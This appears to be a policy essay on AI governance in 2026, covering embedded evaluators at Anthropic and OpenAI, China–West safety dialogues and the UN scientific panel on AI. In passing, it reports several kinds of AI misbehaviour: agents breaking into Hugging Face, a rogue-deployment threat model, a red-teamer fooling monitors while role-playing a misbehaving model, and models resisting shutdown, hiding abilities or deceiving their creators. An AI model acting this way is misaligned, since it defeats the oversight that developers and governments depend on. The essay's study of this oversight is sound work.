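Outside evaluators can still contradict a company. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research and development. Anthropic had based this claim partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's reviewers would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but they accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

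The review is reassuring about METR's independence but less so about the system. Anthropic submitted a weak argument for an important claim, and the public found out because Anthropic had agreed to the review.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough. A company may use a model internally for months before release, and the worst failures could happen then. Much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot examine by questioning a model. Models can also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo argues that testing a final version could not have caught problems like the one that led OpenAI's agents to break into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, because these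 problems arose much earlier in development.

For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost at once if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes.

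After the Hugging Face break-in, the companies offered evaluators more independence and access. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that in negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would reach competitors. They discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded in one company from working in another at the same time. The fear is understandable because people in the field change jobs so often, but one of Reuters' sources pointed out that a company's secrets can overlap with the information needed to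 judge a model's risk.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their reports. Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

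OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. The terms differ considerably. The table compares those for METR's team at Anthropic and two of the teams at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | from October 2026 | four months | six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | risk from Anthropic's models | whether models covertly work against their developers | how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
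| Access | "employee-like" | selected models, records and staff | a handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Limits on publication | required redactions, but no veto | redactions; nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | redactions; nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

At OpenAI, METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. He welcomes the four choices of evaluator but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*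 that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

The critics' best evidence is that assessors have limited contact with OpenAI's employees. Sydney Von Arx, who co-wrote METR's time-horizon paper and now runs a research group called Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without prior approval, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An engineer with doubts about a model is unlikely to raise them under those conditions. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

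The restriction on Transluce seems the most damaging. The main argument for placing evaluators inside a company is that serious risks can arise before release, yet Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use. The safety committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full findings, which is useful if the committee acts on them, but governments will not see them.

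Redactions have already limited what outsiders can learn from Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely stated how much risk they saw, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Almost nothing important was redacted from the earlier report on four companies. The two reports covered different subjects, but evaluators who get deeper access may often be able to publish less of what they learn.

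Relying on confidential evidence is awkward for a network whose authority comes from measurement. Nguyen and Fithian could re-analyse METR's time horizon because METR published its method and data. Other scientists cannot do the same with evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, so a government has to trust METR's judgment much as it previously had to trust the company's. Trusting METR is still better, because it has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

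The companies still choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. Both developers have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the details of access depend on private agreements. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its terms.

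## Unofficial dialogue between Chinese and Western experts

The international network of testing institutes does not include China, whose companies are the closest rivals of the leading American developers. Chinese and Western scientists have instead compared their views on extreme risks mostly through unofficial dialogue, in which experts talk without government authority. Diplomats call this Track II, or Track 1.5 when officials attend in a private capacity.

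### How the talks work

Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, advise organisers on running such meetings. Participants speak for themselves, even if they have contacts in government. Under the Chatham House rule they may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so an engineer can admit that a safeguard fails without being publicly named. Organisers can also keep the guest list secret. This makes it easier for people to attend but harder for outsiders to take the meeting seriously, so some organisers may prefer to announce only part of the list.

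Guest and colleagues see a practical use for publishing a summary afterwards. A Chinese developer might skip an expensive precaution because it expects its American rivals to skip it, and the Americans might reason the same way. If experts from both countries have said publicly that they are worried, each side has a little more reason to expect the other to take the precaution.

The talks can also do harm. A scientist who explains a safeguard in detail might reveal how to build a stronger model, so participants are advised to discuss concepts and leave out technical specifics. People in the participants' home countries may also suspect them of helping an adversary. Organizers can make this suspicion less likely by inviting guests from third countries, meeting in a fairly neutral location, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and using funders whom neither side regards as partisan.

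Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government than the American participants have to theirs. The Beijing Academy of AI, for example, develops advanced models with money from the central government and the city. Chinese participants may therefore be unable to say everything they think, and their listeners cannot always tell a personal opinion from an approved one. But these ties also give them more direct access to officials. Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences were in a similar position.

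Guest and colleagues knew the research on epistemic communities and cited nuclear arms control as a reason to expect results from unofficial dialogue. One of those colleagues, Fynn Heide, now heads the organisation that runs the best-known series of such dialogues.

### Five meetings in thirty months

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin. The safety research non-profit FAR.AI organised it with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Heide's Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, started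 as a project within FAR.AI and had become an independent non-profit by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

Some of the money for the dialogues comes from the Packard Foundation, an American charity. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. These are small sums for a channel between two great powers, though a sceptical Chinese official could point out that they come from the American side.

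The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* for the first four meetings and on Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) for the fifth.

| Meeting | Some of the signatories | Agreed statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | the four founders; an OECD official | coordinated research and governance, so that uncontrolled frontier AI does not pose "unacceptable risks to humanity" |
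| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton; the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying; the head of the developer Zhipu | a ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; the head of Singapore's AI safety institute | AI safety as a "global public good"; emergency agreements, safety guarantees from developers, and money for ways to verify them |
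| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Hinton; an Anthropic researcher; a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun | tests before release and monitoring afterwards; red lines that others can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | the four founders | protection of vital infrastructure; tests that can delay a release; compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

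The demands have become more specific and less absolute. In 2023 Bengio said that developers should demonstrate safety before training a system. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes Russell as adding that if they cannot, "they cannot build or deploy their systems". The Beijing signatories wanted to prohibit certain kinds of system. Sixteen months later, many of the same people declared in Shanghai that some existing systems had shown "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". On a plain reading, developers had crossed or come close to the line on deception, and development had continued. The scientists now asked for verifiable red lines and an international body to coordinate verification.

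Misuse was the main subject in London, and loss of control got only a brief mention near the end. The signatories wrote that, on current trends, attackers with very little capacity would gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree, in a legal compact, on levels of ability that would trigger testing and, where warranted, a delayed release. Verified defenders would get early access to the model and fix the weaknesses it found. Misuse is easier for rivals to discuss than loss of control because criminals threaten both China and the United States.

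The signatories considered delay particularly important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can't be recalled after release. Such a rule would heavily affect Chinese developers, who release many of their best models with open weights. Three months later, President Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, still expected stricter rules on what Chinese companies can release. If China withheld an open model for the reasons given in London, that would be better evidence of the scientists' influence than similar wording.

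The two sides may also read the same statement differently. Tsinghua AIR published the London text in English and in an official Chinese translation. The English version puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The English footnote defines "non-state actors" as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities able and willing to misuse AI, while the Chinese footnote defines them as actors without a government's authorisation. A private company that hacks on a ministry's orders could count under the English definition but not the Chinese one. These differences are probably accidents of translation, but a negotiator would have to resolve them. Guest and colleagues had recommended that organisers draw up glossaries.

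The organisers have taken the statements to officials in person. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. In Venice, policymakers joined the scientists to discuss next steps. After the Shanghai talks, the scientists again met senior Chinese officials. TMTPost reports that on 24 July the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, met Hinton and other guests of that year's World AI Conference.

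The US government is harder to reach this way. None of the five meetings took place in the United States, and the organisers' accounts of the first four mention no comparable session with senior American officials. The enthusiasm of officials in Beijing is also weak evidence, since the organisers reported it and the officials had promised nothing.

### Singapore's list of research priorities

Singapore's government took a less confrontational approach in 2025, hosting a conference where researchers from Chinese and Western institutions looked for safety research that almost everyone would consider valuable. They published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) on 8 May. It divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them in use. One section covers how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

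A research agenda is easier to sign than a red line because it does not require anyone to stop doing anything. Rival developers can also share some of this research without giving up much competitive advantage. Both sides benefit from knowing whether a test can be fooled, for instance, and a better test does not by itself make anyone's model stronger. An updated edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), keeps the section on loss of control and sorts the priorities by policy area, presumably so that officials can find the ones that concern them. However, an agenda changes little unless somebody funds the research, and neither edition commits a government to fund it.

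### How loss of control entered Chinese policy

The Chinese participants in these talks come mostly from a few institutions. Tsinghua employs Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan, a policy scholar who has advised the government on AI for years. Zeng Yi, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the 2025 dialogue. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), the laboratory has also worked with Concordia AI, whose founder signed the Shanghai statement, on a framework that requires testing models for extreme risks before release.

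In February 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) joined these institutions as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes elsewhere. It is a network of existing bodies and, unlike the British institute, has no large testing staff of its own. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Yao, Xue and Zeng among the association's leaders, and all three have signed IDAIS statements. Soon after the association was founded, Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". That July, it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, according to a *Special Edition* of the newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

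The clearest written record is the AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance that a national standards committee known as TC260 has issued in three versions. SESEC, a European project, published an edition of the first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which gives its purpose as implementing the Global AI Governance Initiative that China announced in October 2023. Government bodies, research organisations and leading companies drafted the second version together, according to Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). The second version also introduced graded levels of risk, as CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* notes. The table lists the main Chinese texts alongside the dialogues.

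| Date | Chinese official text | Nearest dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | the ambassador to the UN asks countries to prevent "risks beyond human control" and keep the ability to "press the stop button" | none yet; the first was three months later |
| 9 September 2024 | Framework 1.0: AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people | Beijing, six months earlier, on self-copying and power-seeking |
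| 15 September 2025 | Framework 2.0: preventing loss of control becomes one of the guiding principles | Shanghai, two months earlier, on deception and control |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi calls for measures to "forestall loss of control" | London, three months earlier, mainly on misuse |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0: AI's development "may exceed human anticipation and control"; models may disobey and deceive | Shanghai, fourteen months earlier, on deception |

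The first version of the framework is the strongest evidence for the dialogues' influence. The Beijing signatories had singled out systems that copy themselves and seek power, and TC260 listed both six months later. Zhang has said that many governments, "including China", used the IDAIS statements as references for their policies, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. But Zhang co-founded the dialogues and had reason to think well of them. TC260 also warned about self-awareness, which was not among the Beijing red lines, so its drafters had at least one other source. They could also have learned about self-copying and power-seeking from Western books and papers, which had discussed both for a decade.

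The dates suggest that the general concern developed within China. Chinese ethics norms published in 2021 already said that AI should always remain under human control, and the ambassador's speech came before the scientists met at Ditchley. The leadership evidently also had its own adviser on the subject. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in Shanghai that July that self-improving AI systems could escape control. Zheng did not sign any of the first four IDAIS statements.

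Early Chinese references to control do not prove that officials shared Bengio's reasoning. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina that "controllability" has appeared regularly in Chinese AI policy and can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati considers Xi's 2026 speech his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI, but is not sure that he meant misaligned systems. An essay published the day before the speech in the party's main theory journal used human control in a wider sense that included preserving people's judgment and power.

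Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group offers a third explanation in the same forum. While Chinese models lagged behind, the dangers of the most capable systems seemed distant to Chinese decision makers. As the models approached the frontier, both those dangers and the prestige of discussing them responsibly became more relevant to China. By 2026 officials could also draw on plenty of published evidence. Framework 3.0 covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities in tests or broke out of containment.

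The dialogues probably helped to turn an existing demand for controllable AI into a list of specific dangerous things that machines might do. They may also have assured Chinese officials that Western scientists who raised these dangers were not just trying to slow China down. They are much less likely to have created the concern.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Both governments signed the Bletchley declaration, and their officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. IDAIS is an unlikely source for this agreement, since it has mostly dealt with other dangers. A separate dialogue between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had discussed military AI since 2019, so it is the more likely source if unofficial talks contributed.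 Both governments gave up little by agreeing, because neither wanted to let a machine control its nuclear weapons.

Government talks resumed under President Trump on the subject the scientists had just chosen in London. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, presents this as part of a wider convergence among governments on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that behave unpredictably, the last of which it calls the most debated. The London meeting probably did not prompt the protocol, because Bessent spoke only weeks later and governments rarely prepare a protocol with a rival that fast. The scientists and officials were more likely responding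 to the same events.

At a meeting with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. He left export controls on chips out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two sides agreed to create the alert channel and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House called this a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had adopted the American term, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also used "artificial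 intelligence".

The visit produced no binding rules. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Trump as intending to "leave it exactly where it is" on regulation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi were to advance the dialogue at a meeting in Shenzhen the following week, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes (2026) noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that public statements did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

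The channel resembles what the scientists had asked for. In Venice they proposed emergency agreements, and in London they wanted leading AI countries to share information on cyber threats. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, goes further, stating that Track II statements have "informed" official negotiations. That is a modest claim, because negotiators can read a statement without changing their plans. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, so Bessent did not need the scientists to give him the idea. OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company's computers two months before he made the proposal. The case that the dialogues influenced policy would be stronger if the two governments adopted their less obvious ideas, such as delaying the release of a model that reaches an agreed level of hacking ability.

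### An organisation based in Shanghai

China has meanwhile started to build its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Chinese officials describe it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation.

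Schaefer thinks the organisation is meant to compete with Western-led bodies and draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. The offer may appeal to governments that cannot afford the best American models and had no part in designing existing institutions. Schaefer would want to see a broader range of members before concluding that the organisation is gaining support, since China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have not been very successful.

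The scientists in Shanghai had asked for an international body to coordinate safety standards and verify compliance with red lines. The new organisation could do some of that work, but its purpose as described so far is mainly to spread access to AI. China's government accepted the idea of an institution but gave it a task that suits Chinese interests.

### Rivalry, trust and the power to define risk

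In *Existential Risk*, a thesis covering 2015 to 2024, Kalish (2025) asks why AI safety researchers failed to gain lasting influence in either the United States or China, although they had many attributes of an epistemic community. Kalish attributes this failure to competition between great powers. In the United States, early interest in regulation under Biden gave way to political division, pressure to deregulate and a wish to deploy AI for strategic advantage. In China, experts sat on official bodies, but the government prioritized ideological conformity and national security.

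Kalish's argument about the United States still holds up, given what Trump said in September. The argument about China needs some qualification because Kalish finished writing in April 2025, before the second and third frameworks and Xi's speech. But these changed official language more than obligations. Lu notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on developers of the underlying models and focuses on how companies use those models. If influence means binding rules, Kalish is still mostly right about both countries.

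*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a Geneva Graduate Institute study by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, suggests that the groups specialists in the field trust most have little power over outcomes. The study combined desk research with a survey and semi-structured interviews in 2025–26. Respondents rated different groups out of five for qualities such as trustworthiness, willingness to share safety information and alignment with the public interest. Academic researchers averaged 3.67, the highest score, and companies 2.54, the lowest. The study concludes that researchers and civil society lack the means to shape outcomes, whereas companies control the models.

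Only 17 people answered the general survey, and few of them worked for companies. Ebner and colleagues reply that academics were just as scarce and gave their own group a lower score than it received on average, so they did not inflate its score. The sample is still too small for the exact numbers to mean much. The study also concentrates on Latin America, with African countries as a comparison, so its findings may not apply to talks between China and the West.

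Two of its conclusions are relevant anyway. The first is that companies should send the people who build models, not policy staff, which IDAIS has done to some extent by including researchers from Anthropic and ByteDance. The second is that cooperation is most feasible on training officials, reporting incidents and agreeing on lists of risks, because none of these requires revealing sensitive technical details. Of these, the US and Chinese governments started with incident reporting.

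A scholar at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy doubts that experts can stand outside the rivalry between countries. In Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), the scholar argues that countries now compete to define AI risk, and that governments choose a story about risk first and then find technical threats to fit it. In this account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley as both the source of danger and an indispensable partner in containing it. Europe's emphasis on ethics extends its expertise in regulation, and China's description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance.

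This argument explains differences of emphasis well, but not why scientists from rival countries keep signing the same lists of dangers. Some of those dangers can also be tested, such as whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, and the answer does not depend on who asks. The scholar's Chinese example also fits the argument poorly, because Bengio, Hinton and Russell all signed the Venice statement that called AI safety a global public good. Chinese diplomats may have borrowed the phrase from the scientists, or Chinese participants may have brought to Venice a phrase that their diplomats already liked. This is hard to find out because the Chatham House rule, which lets participants speak freely, also hides much of the evidence needed to study their influence.

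In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, another Tsinghua scholar, argues that the two countries should not wait until they trust each other. Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections, so neither side had to depend on the other's good intentions. Dong proposes rigorous tests of a model's most troubling abilities before release. But a seismometer can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, whereas testing a model requires its owner's consent unless the model is free to download. Many of China's best models are, so American evaluators can already examine them on their own computers, but Chinese evaluators cannot do the same with the strongest American models.

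## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

Talks between the United States and China exclude nearly all the countries that the results will affect. The United Nations set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI partly for those countries. The panel's forty experts assess existing research for all 193 member states and, like the team behind the International AI Safety Report, do not recommend policies. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

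### The 118 missing countries

The panel began as a proposal by the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. The group counted how many countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, the Council of Europe's treaty talks and the Bletchley declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, had joined none.

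The count exaggerates the exclusion a little. One of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, which other countries had no chance to join. The count also leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 of its members adopted, because UNESCO is part of the UN. But adopting a recommendation does not give a government staff who can evaluate an AI model. The panel's July 2026 report for the United Nations repeats the figure of 118 and adds that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. It says that most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up.

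The advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue at which every government could discuss AI. Governments endorsed both that September in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact, but left the details for later.

### Who would steer the panel

Tony Oweke negotiated those details on behalf of 134 developing countries and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that the developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and more say in nominating its members. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel that governments might use to influence the experts.

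Both positions rested on principle, but they also suited the countries that held them. Experts chosen purely for their scientific reputation would come disproportionately from American and European universities, so governments there had less to fear from letting them work independently. Developing countries had more reason to worry that independent scientists would neglect their questions, such as whether a model works in their languages.

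Keeping technology companies at a distance was easier to agree on. While the talks were under way, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which companies and civil society would each get an advisory council, and each working group could include up to three experts with ties to industry. The panel's published mandate is looser. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel can form working groups and consult outside experts informally.

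Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN itself, whose agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donor money. Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and turned to a wider group of agencies. In practice, the office still has much of that role, because its head coordinates the secretariat, with staff from UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency.

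The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, said that their "considerable flexibility" in the talks did not mean they had given up their priorities. The European Union's speaker was pleased. The richer countries had largely won the argument about government guidance, and the developing countries had secured a panel with a broad membership and a forum open to everyone.

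The United States let the resolution pass without a vote. It did demand a vote that morning on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and was the only country to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

### Forty names, two votes against

An open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres recommended forty of the applicants. He had to weigh expertise, discipline, region and gender, and give "due consideration" to government nominations. The list had 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two people of any nationality.

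Eight members are listed under African countries. Nationality overstates the geographical spread somewhat, because some members work abroad. Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, is a professor at Princeton, and Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. Still, the spread is much wider than in the OECD's 2018 expert group. The list also includes the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who, with Thomas Metzinger, had complained that the EU's ethicists were a fig leaf.

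In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. Its delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on its core missions. She described AI as a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. The General Assembly appointed the forty panel members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 member states recorded no vote.

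Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia nominated. Its delegate said this person had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose one name without opposing the other 39. The United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, gives no reason for Tunisia's abstention or Paraguay's vote.

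The panel had not yet met, so the United States cannot have been objecting to its findings. That same month, the United States was not among the countries backing the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. The vote makes it more likely that this was also an objection to taking part rather than to the science. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still serve on the panel in a personal capacity.

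### Faster than the IPCC, with fewer rules

Oweke considers the panel a similar kind of body to the IPCC but thinks the differences between them will determine whether governments trust the panel. The table also includes the International AI Safety Report because Bengio has a leading role in both the report and the panel.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the experts | a bureau of scientists, from nominees | the chair | the Secretary-General recommends, the General Assembly appoints |
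| Full reports | every six to seven years | about once a year | once a year |
| Who approves the text | governments, line by line for the summary | the chair | the panel |
| Who sets the procedure | all member governments | Britain, in rules published in 2024 | the panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs |

The panel can also publish thematic briefs between its annual reports. These undergo less scientific scrutiny so that the panel can respond to an event within weeks.

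The panel's weak point is its lack of agreed procedures, shown in the last row of the table. At the IPCC, governments settled in advance how authors handle conflicts of interest, review drafts and reach decisions. Resolution 79/325 leaves all this open. Oweke says this is because governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The panel's forty experts, who meet mostly online and few of whom are familiar with UN procedure, therefore had to invent their own rules while writing their first report. They are unpaid, according to a UN official quoted by Citizen Portal.

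On the day of the vote, Britain's delegate asked the panel's new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish what they decided. China's delegate asked that the panel treat building up countries' own capacity as a "core issue".

### What the first report treats as settled

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. The report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The main findings have no labels like the IPCC's "high confidence" or "medium confidence", so readers have to judge from the wording how sure the panel is.

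The panel is most confident about how capable AI has become and who controls it. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level scientific reasoning, the best models answered about 95% of questions correctly, up from 36% in 2023. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week. The United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China hosted 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13.

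It also treats several harms as established. Models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. Chatbots that agree with whatever users say have contributed to severe mental health crises, some of them fatal. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. In laboratory tests, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

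The panel is less certain about what will happen next and which remedies work. It says the gap between abilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and that risks from many agents interacting are "still poorly understood". Dozens of governance instruments are in use, but hardly anyone has measured their real-world effects. The panel also repeats the warning in Bengio's other report about an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and too late.

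The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but its main findings include little open disagreement. On employment, for example, the panel cites an American study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, and Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers. Economists could also disagree about whether AI caused the decline, and a finance minister would want to know that before copying Danish institutions.

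The panel treats open-weight models more fairly. A country that downloads a model can keep sensitive data at home, and the developer cannot cut off access. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see them do it. The panel presents both sides without choosing between them, as it should, because it may not prescribe policy.

### Undisclosed interests and borrowed evidence

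A week after the release, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most thorough criticism, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the panel has not shown that it is independent. Virginia Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea. She is also the ethicist who threatened to leave the EU's expert group in 2018–19 if its guidelines kept a section on long-term risks.

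Tucker and colleagues' first complaint is about funding and members' interests. The report names its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from technology. It does not give the amounts or any conditions, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture, but they want the panel to publish each member's declaration, as the European Medicines Agency does in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them.

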